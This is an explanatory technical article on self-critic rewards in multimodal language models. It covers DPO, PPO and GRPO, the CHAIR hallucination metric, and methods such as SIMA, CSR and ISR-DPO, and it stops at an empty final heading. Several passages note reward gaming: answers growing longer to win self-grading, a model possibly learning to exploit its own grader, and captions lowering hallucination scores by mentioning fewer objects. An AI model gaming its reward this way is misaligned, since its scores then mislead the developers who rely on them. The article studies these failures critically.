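# Self-critic rewards: how multimodal models score their own outputs by token, sentence and whole answer

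## What a self-critic reward is and where it enters training

A self-critic reward is a training score that a model computes for its own output. The models covered here are multimodal language models, which take images or video as well as text and, in some designs, produce images. After a model's initial training, developers often train it further to describe pictures more accurately, and they need a signal of which answers are good. That signal can come from people comparing answers, from a stronger model, or from a fixed test such as a match with a known answer. A self-critic reward comes instead from the model being trained, or from one of its parts, so it needs no annotators or answer key.

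*Self-Improvement in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) surveys how these models produce their own training data. It treats the self-critic as a form of verification, the step that decides which generated data to trust. Verification can use rules, such as a majority vote over several answers, feedback from an environment such as a game, or a model. That model can be a separate peer or, in the self-critic's case, the generator itself. The survey names three levels at which a self-critic can score and gives a 2024 method as an example of each. FiSAO scores tokens (words or pieces of words, the units a language model writes at each step), CSR scores sentences, and SIMA compares whole answers. The survey also warns that self-evaluation can suffer from the model's own bias or hallucinations.

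### One round of training

Most of these methods start from a model with three parts. A vision encoder turns the image into numerical vectors. A connector, sometimes just a single projection layer, maps those vectors into the form the language decoder uses to represent words. The language decoder takes the result and the user's prompt and generates an answer token by token, computing a probability for every possible next token at each step. Most of the early experiments used LLaVA-1.5, an open model from 2023 that has this structure and comes in versions with 7 and 13 billion parameters.

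A round of training begins with a picture and a prompt, such as a request for a description. The model writes several candidate answers, which differ because it draws tokens at random according to their probabilities. Each candidate gets a score, and the training program either turns the scores into preference pairs (two answers to one prompt, one marked better and one worse) or uses them as numerical rewards. An optimiser then changes the model's weights to make answers like the higher-scoring ones more probable. The updated model can start the next round. If the same weights also score the answers, the update changes how the model scores as well as how it writes.

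Deng and colleagues distinguish self-critic rewards from self-refinement, in which a model revises an answer within a conversation without changing its weights. The self-critic reward enters training only at the scoring step. Later steps are the same whether the scores come from people, rules or the model itself.

### Turning scores into an update

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, trains on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the loss for one pair, which training averages over all pairs, as

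$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[h(y_w) - h(y_l)]\big), \qquad h(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

Here x is the prompt (image and text), y_w the better answer and y_l the worse one. π_θ is the model in training, π_ref a frozen reference copy, σ the logistic function, and β a constant that sets how strongly the loss keeps the model close to the reference. The quantity h(y) is the change in an answer's log-probability since training began. At the start the two models are identical, so h is zero for both answers and the loss is log 2, or 0.693. If training then doubles the probability of the better answer and halves that of the worse, the loss falls to 0.626 with β = 0.1. The gradient raises the probability of y_w and lowers that of y_l, and it is larger for pairs that the model still ranks in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues found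 that a naive version without this weighting could make the model degenerate. The loss uses only the order of the judge's two scores, not the size of the gap between them.

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) uses numerical rewards. In *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) multiply the ratio of each action's new probability to its old one by the action's advantage, an estimate of how much better the outcome was than expected. In a language model, each action is a token. They clip the ratio, typically at 0.8 and 1.2, so that making a token with a positive advantage more than 20% more probable doesn't improve the training objective any further. The expected outcome comes from a learned value function, in practice often a second network about as large as the model.

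Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) does not use that second network. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced GRPO, samples a group of answers to each question (64 in its experiments), subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Four captions with scores of 4, 2, 2 and 0 get advantages of about 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41, and every token in a caption gets that caption's advantage. A penalty in the loss keeps the model near a reference copy. Because an answer's advantage depends entirely on how its reward compares with the others in its group, developers often run GRPO with far more samples per prompt than PPO, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes. *DeepSeekMath* also describes a variant that rewards each reasoning step, in which a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised rewards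 from the steps that follow.

A self-critic that scores every caption too high by the same amount therefore does no harm. Adding one point to each of the four captions above leaves their advantages unchanged. The model learns nothing when all candidates get the same score, but if the self-critic ranks an inaccurate caption first, training reinforces the inaccuracy.

### Hallucination and how CHAIR counts it

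The inaccuracy that most of this work tries to remove is hallucination: content in an output that the image does not support. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) distinguishes objects that are wrong or plainly absent from objects whose existence the image cannot settle. The usual measure for captions is CHAIR, from Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*. It has two forms:

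$$\text{CHAIR}_I = \frac{\text{invented objects}}{\text{all objects mentioned}} \qquad \text{CHAIR}_S = \frac{\text{captions with an invented object}}{\text{all captions}}$$

In one example, a captioning model described a woman on a cell phone as sitting on a bench, but the photo showed no bench. One of the three objects in the caption is invented, so CHAIR_I is 1/3 and CHAIR_S is 1. A second model's caption for the same photo mentioned only the woman and the phone. For the two captions together, CHAIR_I is 1/5 and CHAIR_S is 1/2.

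For the counting, a program uses a list of synonyms to match the nouns in a caption to the 80 object types in COCO, a large set of labelled everyday photographs. It then compares those types with the image's object labels and human-written captions. This method therefore doesn't detect a wrong colour, a wrong number of dogs or an invented object outside the 80 types.

Recent papers still use CHAIR. *Learning to Instruct for Visual Instruction Tuning* (2025) applies it to 500 random COCO images with a limit of 512 new tokens, and *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026) keeps the same limit and asks for a detailed description. In descriptions of that length, CHAIR_S is much higher than CHAIR_I because one hallucinated object marks the whole caption as hallucinated. A model can lower both scores by mentioning fewer objects. *Exploring Causes and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language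 Models* (2025) guards against this by reporting recall, the share of objects in the image that the caption mentions.

### From text to images

The self-critic idea came to multimodal models from text-only models. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 70B, a text-only model, on 3,200 human-written examples of following instructions and 1,630 examples of grading answers. The model wrote four answers to each new prompt. The same model then graded each answer from 0 to 5, using a prompt that awards one point each for qualities such as relevance and clarity. The researchers averaged three sampled grades for each answer. They then paired the best and worst answers to each prompt, discarded ties, and trained the next model on these preference pairs with DPO. They did this twice, with 3,964 pairs and then 6,942.

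On AlpacaEval 2.0, in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo, the win rate rose from 9.94% to 15.38% and then to 20.44%. The judge's agreement with human rankings of answer pairs also rose, from 78.7% to 80.4% and then to 81.7%. Agreement was 65.1% before training on the grading examples, so most of the improvement came from data based on human rankings, and self-training added three points. The wording of the grading prompt had a larger effect than either. With a different five-point prompt, the same model's agreement fell from 65.1% to 26.6%.

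The win rates may partly reflect answer length, which more than doubled on average, from 1,092 to 2,552. Yuan and colleagues point out that longer answers tend to get higher quality estimates. They also ran the procedure in only one setting and left open whether the model could learn to exploit its own grading. The model improved little at mathematics and logical reasoning. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) addresses this weakness by having the model judge individual reasoning steps. It also describes an extension in which the model grades its own judgements.

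Images add a further difficulty. Zhou, Fan and colleagues (2024), who introduced CSR in *Calibrated Self-Rewarding Vision Language Models*, argue that a multimodal model tends to favour what its language training makes plausible over what the picture shows, both when it writes and when it judges. Older work supports the claim about writing. Rohrbach and colleagues compared captioning errors with the predictions of a language model that never saw the image, and found that the captioners that hallucinated more tended to make the errors a pure language model would make. One captioner, for example, described a fork that wasn't there next to a plate of broccoli. A judge that shares the generator's language decoder may well rate the fork as just as plausible.

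It is less clear how much this hurts. As a baseline, Zhou and colleagues applied the text-style procedure directly to LLaVA-1.5. CHAIR_S improved from 48.8 to 24.0 in the 7B version and from 48.3 to 37.0 in the 13B version, which is hard to reconcile with their claim that the direct approach cannot address the problem. But scores on LLaVA-Bench, a set of open-ended questions about images, dropped from 63.4 to 61.2 for the 7B version and from 70.7 to 65.6 for the 13B. Their main table doesn't include recall, so captions that mention fewer objects could explain part of the CHAIR improvement.

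### Where the score comes from

A model can score its own outputs using at least four different computations, which fail in different ways. In Yuan and colleagues' procedure, the score is a stated judgement. The model reads one answer at a time and writes a grade. Other judges of this kind read two answers together and name the better one.

A likelihood score needs no such reading, because it uses the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens as it wrote them. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026), a theoretical paper, sets the reward of an answer equal to its log-probability under the current model. It classes this as "LLM-as-a-Judge", although the model states no judgement. The paper's training target doubles the log-ratio between two answers, which squares their odds. If a model gives one caption a probability of 0.6 and its only rival 0.4, the odds go from 1.5 to 2.25 and the probabilities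 to 0.69 and 0.31. This helps when the more probable caption is accurate, but it also makes that caption more likely when it contains an invented object.

CLIP, a model trained on image–caption pairs, measures image–text similarity. It turns the picture and the text into vectors, and the angle between them gives the score. The language decoder is not involved, so its learned associations between things that usually occur together cannot directly bias the score. It is debatable whether the score counts as the multimodal model's own, since LLaVA-1.5 uses CLIP's vision encoder but not its text encoder. Deng and colleagues class CSR, which relies on CLIP, as hybrid self-improvement.

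The last possibility is to query the same model a second time. The model gets a new task about the image, such as answering a yes-or-no question about one claim or finding an object from the description it wrote, and its answer determines the score for the original text.

### An older method with a similar name

*Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning* (Rennie, Marcheret and colleagues, 2016) takes its reward from CIDEr, a metric that compares a caption with captions people wrote for the same picture, so it does not use a self-critic reward despite its name. The model contributes only the baseline, which is the CIDEr score of the caption it writes by always taking the most probable word, as it would at test time. The training signal is the score of a sampled caption minus this baseline. If the sampled caption scores 1.1 and the baseline is 0.9, the sampled words become more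 probable, with a weight of 0.2. *A Better Variant of Self-Critical Sequence Training* (2020) uses the word "self-critical" for this baseline alone. *Towards Retrieval-Augmented Architectures for Image Captioning* (2024) replaces the baseline with the mean reward of the sampled captions, which comes close to GRPO.

The method raised the best CIDEr result on COCO's evaluation server from 104.9 to 114.7, but an outside metric can miss errors too. Rohrbach and colleagues found that self-critical training frequently increased hallucination. In the TopDown captioner, CIDEr rose from 107.6 to 117.2, but hallucination, measured by CHAIR_S, also rose from 8.4 to 13.6. One of the five models they compared improved slightly on both. They suspect that CIDEr penalises invented objects too lightly. In *Multi-Modal Reward for Visual Relationships-Based Image Captioning*, Abedi, Karshenas and Adibi (2023)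 argue that a reward based on CIDEr alone ignores the image, so they add a score for the similarity between caption and image.

### One caption at three levels

Take a photo of a cat asleep on a chair, next to a table with a bowl on it. The model writes: "A cat sleeps on a chair. A bowl and a cup stand on the table." There is no cup. The caption mentions five objects and invents one, so its CHAIR_I is 0.20 and its CHAIR_S is 1. A self-critic that noticed the cup might give scores like these, on a made-up scale from 0 to 1:

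| Level | What gets a score | Example scores |
|---|---|---|
| Whole output | the caption | 0.6 |
| Sentence | each of the two sentences | 0.9 for the cat and chair; 0.4 for the bowl, cup and table |
| Token | each object word | cat 0.9, chair 0.9, bowl 0.9, cup 0.1, table 0.9 |

One of the caption's fifteen words, "cup", is wrong. If GRPO uses the single score of 0.6 and the other candidates scored higher, it makes all fifteen words less probable, including the accurate sentence about the cat. Sentence scores limit the penalty to the nine words of the sentence with the error, eight of which are correct. Token scores can penalize "cup" alone, provided the scorer can detect from that word and the picture that there is no cup.

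DPO can also confine the update to part of a caption, even when each caption gets only one verdict. Suppose the better caption in the pair reads "A cat sleeps on a chair. A bowl stands on the table." The two captions are identical up to the word "bowl", so the terms for the shared opening cancel in the loss, and the update acts only on the words from "bowl" onward.

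## Scoring whole outputs by asking the model which answer is better

A multimodal model can produce a preference pair by writing two answers and then judging which is better. SIMA, the survey's example of a self-critic that compares whole answers, does this with LLaVA-1.5. In *Enhancing Visual-Language Modality Alignment in Large Vision Language Models via Self-Improvement*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) took about 17,000 prompts from LLaVA's instruction-tuning data, some asking for detailed descriptions and some for reasoning about a picture. For each prompt, the model wrote one answer by greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, and another by random sampling.

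The same model then received the image, the question, both answers and a critic prompt. The prompt lists three criteria, which are whether an answer accurately describes the objects, their relationships and their attributes, and then gives two worked examples. The model had to compare each answer with a reference and then write the number of the better answer. The chosen and rejected answers formed a preference pair for DPO. Training took three passes over the data for the 7B version and one for the 13B version, which tended to overfit.

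### The answer key in the prompt

Self-critic rewards usually need no answer key, but SIMA's critic prompt includes the ground-truth answer to the question as a reference. Wang and colleagues give two reasons for including it. Answers about an image can be objectively right or wrong, unlike judgments of helpfulness or tone, so the judge should have something to check them against. The model had also already trained on these reference answers during instruction tuning, so reusing them adds no new data.

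The second reason is true of the data but doesn't settle whether the judgement is the model's own. If the model had fully absorbed the reference answers, it would not need to see them again when judging. All three criteria define accuracy by agreement with the reference, so the model could in principle do much of the task by comparing texts, without looking at the picture. The model didn't write the references either, since LLaVA's developers used GPT-4 to create the instruction data. SIMA relies on the model to make the comparison, but most of the facts come from outside. Using references probably protects the judge from some of the generator's hallucinations, but limits the method to pictures that already have a good written answer.

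The reference can also mislead. Under the criterion for objects, an answer should mention as few things as possible that are missing from the reference. If the reference for the cat photo had left out the bowl, a caption that correctly mentioned the bowl would look worse than one that didn't. Both worked examples in the prompt favour the answer that adds less. In one, the reference mentions a single potted plant, the losing answer mentions two plants and a book, and the winning answer mentions no plant.

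### Results, and how accurate the judge was

On LLaVA-1.5-7B, CHAIR_S fell from 50.8 to 40.9 and CHAIR_I from 11.7 to 10.4. The score on LLaVA-Bench, the set of open-ended questions, rose from 63.4 to 66.1. The 13B version improved less, with CHAIR_S falling from 48.6 to 45.8. Further rounds added little, and its CHAIR_S was still 45.4 after the third.

The most informative comparison is with a variant that used the reference as the preferred answer and the model's own answer as the rejected one. It only reached a CHAIR_S of 47.3, even with the same references. Wang and colleagues argue more generally that text from another model differs too much from what the model in training would write. The model can then lower its DPO loss by learning the style of the preferred text, with little effect on its errors. Two answers from the same model are closer in style, so more of the difference between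 them is in accuracy.

The researchers also removed the three criteria from the critic prompt and trained again on the same candidate answers. CHAIR_S hardly changed, at 41.5. But the LLaVA-Bench gain disappeared (63.3), and the score on MM-Hal, a hallucination test that GPT grades, rose only from 2.04 to 2.12, compared with 2.30 for the full method. They removed all three criteria at once, so the result doesn't show which one matters.

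The paper measures the judge's accuracy on 500 pairs of answers in which its authors had picked the better one. The model agreed with them on 89.8% of pairs when the prompt included the criteria and 78.2% when it didn't. GPT-4V, using the full prompt, agreed on 95.6%. These figures are high partly because the judge was given the reference answer, and always choosing the second answer would have matched the human labels 63.4% of the time. They are evidence that LLaVA-1.5 can compare two descriptions with a reference description, but much weaker evidence that it can check a description against a picture.

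CHAIR_S was almost the same with the more accurate judge as with the less accurate one, so part of the fall may come from something other than good judgement. A run with randomly chosen winners would help to separate the effect of good judgement from other causes, but Wang and colleagues do not report one.

### Judging without an answer key

The baseline that Zhou and colleagues compared with CSR comes closer to pure self-judgement. They sampled two answers per prompt from LLaVA-1.5 and asked the model which was better. They mention no reference answer or visual criteria. The model had to reply with only "response 1" or "response 2", so it could not write out a comparison first. The roughly 13,000 prompts came from the same two parts of LLaVA's data that SIMA used.

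This roughly halved CHAIR_S in the 7B version but lowered its LLaVA-Bench score. CHAIR_S fell much more than it did with SIMA, but the two papers measured it differently. Zhou and colleagues used 500 images and reported a CHAIR_I of 14.9 for the untrained 7B model, while Wang and colleagues used 5,000 images and reported 11.7.

Shorter or more cautious answers could explain both changes. Mentioning fewer objects lowers CHAIR, and a grader of open-ended answers may mark a caption down for what it leaves out. Zhou and colleagues don't give an average length for this baseline, but the two forms of CHAIR allow a rough check. If every mention had the same independent chance of being invented, the number of objects per caption would be about

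$$n \approx \frac{\ln(1-\text{CHAIR}_S)}{\ln(1-\text{CHAIR}_I)}$$

| Training | CHAIR_S | CHAIR_I | Implied objects per caption | LLaVA-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIMA, 7B | 50.8 → 40.9 | 11.7 → 10.4 | 5.7 → 4.8 | 63.4 → 66.1 |
| SIMA without criteria, 7B | 50.8 → 41.5 | 11.7 → 10.8 | 5.7 → 4.7 | 63.4 → 63.3 |
| Plain self-judgement, 7B | 48.8 → 24.0 | 14.9 → 6.7 | 4.1 → 4.0 | 63.4 → 61.2 |
| Plain self-judgement, 13B | 48.3 → 37.0 | 14.1 → 8.8 | 4.3 → 5.0 | 70.7 → 65.6 |

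Real hallucinations tend to cluster, so the implied counts are only a rough guide, but they don't suggest that the plain baseline worked by mentioning fewer objects. SIMA's count does fall, and the trained model's caption is shorter in both before-and-after examples that Wang and colleagues print (56 words instead of 79, and 79 instead of 88). SIMA's LLaVA-Bench score still rose. CSR, in the same paper as the plain baseline, lowered CHAIR_S to 21.0 with answers only 6% shorter, so a large fall in CHAIR_S does not require much shorter text.

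The plain baseline may also give vaguer answers, though one caption is weak evidence for this. Zhou and colleagues print its caption for a photo of a city bus. The original model's caption has 136 words and includes cars, a building and a traffic light. The baseline's has 117, but the last 56 are remarks about public transport and city life that add no new object. Such remarks give CHAIR few objects to count and would probably earn few marks for detail.

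The fall on LLaVA-Bench may also be partly noise. The benchmark has only 60 questions, and the same untrained 13B model scored 70.7 in one paper and 66.5 in the other. A drop of 2.2 points is small next to that 4.2-point gap, but the 13B model's drop of 5.1 is harder to dismiss. Plain self-judgement also raised the 7B model's accuracy on ScienceQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions, from 66.8 to 69.6, a gain that more cautious captions would not obviously produce. On balance, the plain method seems to have brought some real improvement, but nobody has properly explained why scores for open-ended answers fell.

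### Longer answers in video

Work on video suggests that self-judgement does not naturally make answers shorter. *ISR-DPO* (Ahn, Choi and colleagues, 2024), which presents a method also known as i-SRT, ran the plain procedure on a 7B video model for nine rounds. The preferred answers grew longer as training went on, as they had in Yuan and colleagues' text-only experiments, but they were not always more specific. For example, when asked what two beach soccer teams were wearing, where the correct answer was blue and orange, the plain version wrote a long paragraph in which one team had "lighter colors" and the other "darker hues".

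In ISR-DPO, the model writes a description of the video before judging, using its own description from the previous round as a draft. Given this description, the video, the question and two sampled answers, it then chooses the better answer and explains the choice. The method uses some external supervision, because training starts from a model that had already learned from an outside set of preference pairs. After that, the model judges without a reference answer, and the only information added to the video, question and answers is the description it wrote.

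For whole answers, Ahn and colleagues measured unaided self-judgement by comparing models' choices with those of human annotators on 100 questions, with 15 annotators for each. The plain judge agreed with people 59.0% of the time, and the judge with the description 75.0%. Chance agreement would be 50%, and with 100 questions the margin of error on the 59.0% figure is nearly ten points. The annotators had instructions to penalise digressions, so some of the 16-point improvement may reflect a weaker preference for long answers rather than more accurate perception.

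The plain judge's choices were still useful for training. Averaged over seven sets of video questions, accuracy rose from 70.2% to 75.6% with plain self-judgement and to 77.0% with the descriptions, so a judge not far above chance produced about four-fifths of the total gain. Many pairs may have been so close in quality that a wrong choice did little harm, and DPO averages over thousands of them. The descriptions also had to carry over from round to round. When the model wrote a new one each time, accuracy on two of the seven sets was lower than with no description.

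The gains look smaller on other tests. In *VideoSAVi*, Kulkarni and Fazli (2024) re-ran i-SRT and LLaVA-Hound-DPO, a model trained with the same outside preference data, on six standard video benchmarks. On EgoSchema, which uses three-minute first-person videos, i-SRT scored 46.2 and LLaVA-Hound-DPO scored 36.1. On the other five, the difference ranged from −0.3 to 1.9 points. Kulkarni and Fazli were promoting a rival method, but their results suggest much of the improvement was specific to the kind of question Ahn and colleagues used.

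### A choice or a grade

SIMA, ISR-DPO and the plain baseline all ask the model to choose between two answers, whereas Yuan and colleagues' text-only judge graded one answer at a time. Choosing doesn't require a stable grading scale. Reading two answers side by side also makes differences easier to notice, such as a cup that appears in only one of two captions.

A grade carries more information than a forced choice. Two captions can both earn 1 out of 5, and Yuan and colleagues could discard such ties, whereas a forced choice names a winner even when both answers are bad. Grading also takes fewer judgments for large groups. GRPO requires a number for every answer, and a group of 16 takes 16 grades but 120 comparisons if the judge compares every pair. Neither Wang and colleagues nor Ahn and colleagues tested choices against grades on the same answers, so their results don't show which is more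 accurate for images or video.

When a model chooses between two answers, its choice can depend on their order. The usual check is to show each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time, and discard pairs where the model prefers a different answer the second time. Neither SIMA nor ISR-DPO reports such a check, but SIMA's counts hint at this problem. In the 500 labelled pairs, people preferred the first answer 183 times, while the model chose it 215 times with the criteria and 246 times without them. Combined with the agreement rates, these counts imply that the model without criteria was wrong in 27% of the pairs where people preferred the second answer and 13% of those where they preferred the first. With the criteria, the error rates were about 13% and 5%.

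This looks like a preference for whichever answer comes first, but the model may have preferred sampled text if the answers were always in the same order. In the one pair that Wang and colleagues print in full, the sampled answer comes first and the greedy one second. In training, a preference for the first position only adds noise to the preference pairs if the order is shuffled, but it would systematically reward one way of generating answers if the order is fixed.

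### Errors inside the preferred answer

A single verdict doesn't show where an answer is wrong. In the same printed pair, which describes a picture of an outdoor fruit market, the sampled answer mentions a cell phone that the reference does not, and the judge with criteria rightly prefers the greedy answer. But both answers also mention oranges, and the reference has only bananas and apples. If the oranges are invented, a comparison cannot catch the error, because it counts equally against both answers. DPO then raises the probability of a winning answer that mentions oranges.

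In its explanation, the judge correctly flagged the cell phone. It also claimed that the reference doesn't mention a backpack, but the reference describes a man wearing one. SIMA's training discards the whole explanation and keeps only which answer won. The two answers differ from the first sentence on, so little of the text cancels in the DPO loss, and the penalty falls on the rejected answer's accurate sentences as well as on the mention of the phone.

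*Grad2Reward* (2026) tries to recover some of this detail by turning one judgement per answer into denser rewards within the answer. A model with 1.5 billion parameters did almost as well on four benchmarks when trained on its own judgements as when trained on those of larger models, with up to 30 billion parameters. This is encouraging for self-judgement in general, but the experiments used text-only models, so they don't show whether a small model can check its own text against an image.

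### Tests on newer models

In VideoSAVi, the model writes a question about a video, answers it, criticises the answer and then revises it. Training treats the revised answer as the better one without asking the model to compare the two. Kulkarni and Fazli made 24,000 answer pairs from 4,000 videos this way, over four rounds. Six outside evaluators checked pairs from 516 videos and judged that in 69.2% of the pairs, the question could be answered from the video, the preferred answer was accurate and the rejected one contained clear errors.

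Training raised InternVL2.5's accuracy from 52.0% to 58.8% on EgoSchema and from 69.8% to 74.0% on MVBench, a broad test of video understanding. When Kulkarni and Fazli deliberately reversed the labels on 30% of the pairs, the model still gained 5.1 points on EgoSchema, though only 1.4 on MVBench. This makes it less surprising that ISR-DPO's weak plain judge helped somewhat. Using GPT-4o as the critic produced slightly smaller gains than self-criticism on all three benchmarks in that comparison. The researchers suggest that GPT-4o's feedback led to answers unlike the model's own, much as Wang and colleagues argued about text from other models.

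Qwen2.5-VL, a model from 2025, gained only 0.0 to 0.3 points on each of six benchmarks. Its predecessor, Qwen2-VL, had gained 2.5 to 3.6 points on five of them and lost 0.5 on the other. Kulkarni and Fazli point out that the developers of Qwen2.5-VL had already trained it with DPO. If that explains the smaller gains, the large gains on older models came partly from improvements that developers now make before release, and results from LLaVA-1.5 are a poor guide to what self-judgement would add today.

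A stronger starting model does not guarantee a good judge either. Llama-3.2-11B initially scored only 0.38 on VL-RewardBench, a test for judges of multimodal answers. The training described in *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations* (2025) raised its score to 0.51.

In 2026 the approach also appears in models that generate images. *LatentUM* (2026) generates 16 images for each prompt and trains with GRPO on scores from the part of the same model that interprets images. This judge reads the model's internal features for each image, so the images do not have to be converted to pixels first. Training updates only the part that generates and keeps the judge frozen, so the standard of judgement does not shift as the generator improves. SIMA and ISR-DPO, by contrast, use the updated weights for both judging and writing in any further round. This can cause the scoring function to shift,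 a problem that *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* (2026) treats as a separate kind of failure in image generators.

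## Scoring sentences by likelihood and match with the image

A comparison of two whole answers can't penalise an error that both contain. Calibrated Self-Rewarding (CSR) instead scores each sentence as the model writes it, without prompting the model for a judgement. Each sentence gets one score for the probability the model assigned to it and another for how well it matches the image. CSR uses the weighted sum of the two scores to choose which answers become training data.

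### From sentences to a preference pair

In CSR, Zhou and colleagues produce the candidate answers with a beam search that works sentence by sentence. An ordinary beam search builds a text token by token and keeps the few most probable partial texts at each step. Here, the model proposes several versions of the first sentence, each ending at a full stop, and the program scores them. The program keeps the k highest-scoring and the k lowest-scoring versions, and the model continues from each of these until the answers are complete. The low-scoring versions provide poor answers for the rejected side of the pair. The search also runs in five groups, with a penalty that pushes the groups to differ.

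The idea of guiding a beam search with the model's own scores came from text-only work. In *Self-Evaluation Guided Beam Search for Reasoning*, a language model evaluates each reasoning step, and these evaluations guide the search toward a better final answer. CSR instead uses the search to collect training data.

The program then adds up the sentence scores of each complete answer. It marks the answer with the highest total as preferred and the one with the lowest as rejected. DPO trains on these pairs, using the model from the previous round as the reference. The main experiments repeat this for three rounds on the same set of roughly 13,000 images and prompts. Fine-tuning took about 3.5 hours for LLaVA-1.5-7B and 5 hours for the 13B version, on one A100 GPU.

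The sentence scores therefore affect only the search and the choice of the pair. DPO still trains on two complete answers and a single preference between them, so it also penalizes accurate sentences in the rejected answer, as in SIMA.

Zhou and colleagues have the model generate both the preferred and the rejected answer because they think it can too easily tell outside text from its own. To test this, they had GPT-4 insert errors into the preferred answers in 500 samples. LLaVA-1.5 gave these altered answers clearly lower probabilities than its own rejected answers. This fits the argument Wang and colleagues made for SIMA, but the test did not compare models trained on the two kinds of pair.

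### The two scores

For a sentence s with N tokens, written about an image x_v in response to a prompt x, the scores are

$$R_T(s) = \prod_{t=1}^{N} P(r_t \mid x, r_1, \dots, r_{t-1}), \qquad R_I(s) = \max\big(100 \cos(\mathcal{F}_I(x_v), \mathcal{F}_T(s)),\, 0\big)$$

$$R(s) = \lambda\, R_I(s) + (1-\lambda)\, R_T(s)$$

R_T, the likelihood score, is the product of the probabilities that the model assigned to the sentence's tokens. R_I, the image–text similarity score, is 100 times the cosine of the angle between F_I and F_T, CLIP's vectors for the image and the sentence, with negative values set to zero. The constant λ sets the balance between the two scores, and Zhou and colleagues used 0.9, which puts most of the weight on R_I.

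They call R_T an "instruction-following score", but the formula uses the instruction only as part of the model's input. A sentence scores well if the model was likely to write it, whether because of the picture or because of habits from language training. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) describes a related danger in text-only models. At first, its self-generated reward tracked correctness, and training on it worked about as well as training on known answers. Later, the reward came to reflect the model's confidence instead. R_T measures confidence from the start, so CSR depends on R_I to score how well the sentence matches the picture.

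Suppose a sentence has 12 tokens, each with a probability of 0.8, and its cosine similarity with the image is 0.28. The likelihood score R_T is 0.8 to the twelfth power, or about 0.07, and the image score R_I is 28. With λ at 0.9, the image term adds 25.2 to the total and the likelihood term adds 0.007.

Another sentence, also with 12 tokens, might have a probability of 0.95 per token and a cosine of 0.278. Its R_T is 0.54, almost eight times as high as the first sentence's, but it ranks lower because its total is 25.07 against 25.21. R_T cannot exceed 1, so the likelihood term adds at most 0.1, and a cosine difference of about 0.0011 is enough to outweigh it. As printed, the formula therefore ranks sentences almost entirely by CLIP score, and likelihood affects the order only when those scores are nearly equal.

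### Whether both terms matter

The experiments don't fit the printed formula. Zhou and colleagues trained versions of the 7B model with each score alone and with different values of λ. They measure overall performance by averaging twelve benchmark scores on a 100-point scale, counting each CHAIR score as 100 minus its value. The averages below for λ = 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 were calculated in the same way from their published scores.

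| Reward used in training, 7B | Average | CHAIR_S | LLaVA-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 66.61 | 48.8 | 63.4 |
| R_T only (λ = 0) | 68.46 | not reported | not reported |
| λ = 0.1 | 69.31 | 40.8 | 66.7 |
| λ = 0.5 | 70.77 | 28.2 | 68.2 |
| λ = 0.9 | 72.09 | 21.0 | 71.1 |
| R_I only (λ = 1) | 67.49 | not reported | not reported |

The reported results suggest that the printed formula is not the one in use. Under that formula, λ = 0.9 and λ = 1 would rank nearly all sentences identically and produce nearly identical models, but removing the likelihood term worsens the result by 4.6 points. CHAIR_S also differs between λ = 0.5 and λ = 0.9, although the image term would dominate in both. Zhou and colleagues report an average reward of 0.49 for preferred answers in the first round, while the printed formula would give a single sentence with a cosine of 0.28 a score of 25.

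The most likely explanation is that the training program put the two scores on similar scales before adding them, a step the paper's formulas leave out. Scale can change which sentence ranks higher. Without the factor of 100, the two sentences in the example above would score 0.259 and 0.304, so the more probable one would rank higher.

In the ablation, both terms together score 72.39, which matches the model after five rounds rather than the three used in the main results. The extra rounds account for only 0.3 points of the difference. In the 13B model, R_T alone added almost nothing (68.12, from a base of 68.08), R_I alone reached 69.23 and both together reached 71.95. The combination was clearly best in both sizes, so the two scores seem to complement each other. But the plain self-judgement baseline, averaged by the same rule, reaches 70.3 for the 7B model, which is higher than either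 score achieved alone.

### How length enters the scores

CSR's R_T is the product of a sentence's token probabilities, so it shrinks with every token. At 0.8 per token, R_T is 0.26 for a sentence of 6 tokens, 0.07 for 12 tokens and 0.005 for 24. A short sentence therefore scores higher than a long one even if the model gave every token the same probability. Beam-search software usually corrects for length. MindNLP divides the summed log-probabilities by a power of the length, and SpeechBrain, a speech-processing toolkit, divides scores by length by default. Dividing the summed log-probabilities by length would give all three sentences the same score, but R_T has no such correction.

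Summing over sentences has the opposite effect. No sentence can have a negative score, so adding one never lowers the total. With the printed formula and weights, four sentences with a cosine of 0.30 each total 108, and five with a cosine of 0.25 each total 112.5. The longer answer scores higher, even though each of its sentences matches the image less well.

This effect was probably weaker in practice than the formula implies. In the first round, preferred answers had an average reward about 7% higher than rejected ones, whereas adding a fifth sentence to a four-sentence answer would raise its reward by roughly 25%. Either the two answers in a pair usually had the same number of sentences, or the program averaged the scores instead of adding them.

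### What CLIP can and can't check

R_I uses CLIP's text encoder, which is not part of LLaVA-1.5, and a vision encoder that corresponds to LLaVA-1.5's own. Because the text encoder has a length limit, Zhou and colleagues cap each newly generated piece of text at 74 tokens.

CLIP reduces a whole sentence to one vector, so a single wrong object may lower the cosine very little. In "A bowl and a cup stand on the table", for example, only the cup does not match the cat photo. The FiSAO paper criticises sentence scores and scores tokens instead. CLIP can also struggle with text that combines several objects and attributes, so it may miss the relations between objects and give "the bowl is on the table" and "the table is on the bowl" similar scores.

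The text encoder also processes each sentence without the ones before it. If a caption continues "It is half full of milk", CLIP's text input doesn't show what "it" refers to. Such a sentence can be accurate and still score poorly, while one that lists typical objects for the scene would probably score well.

### Results over five rounds

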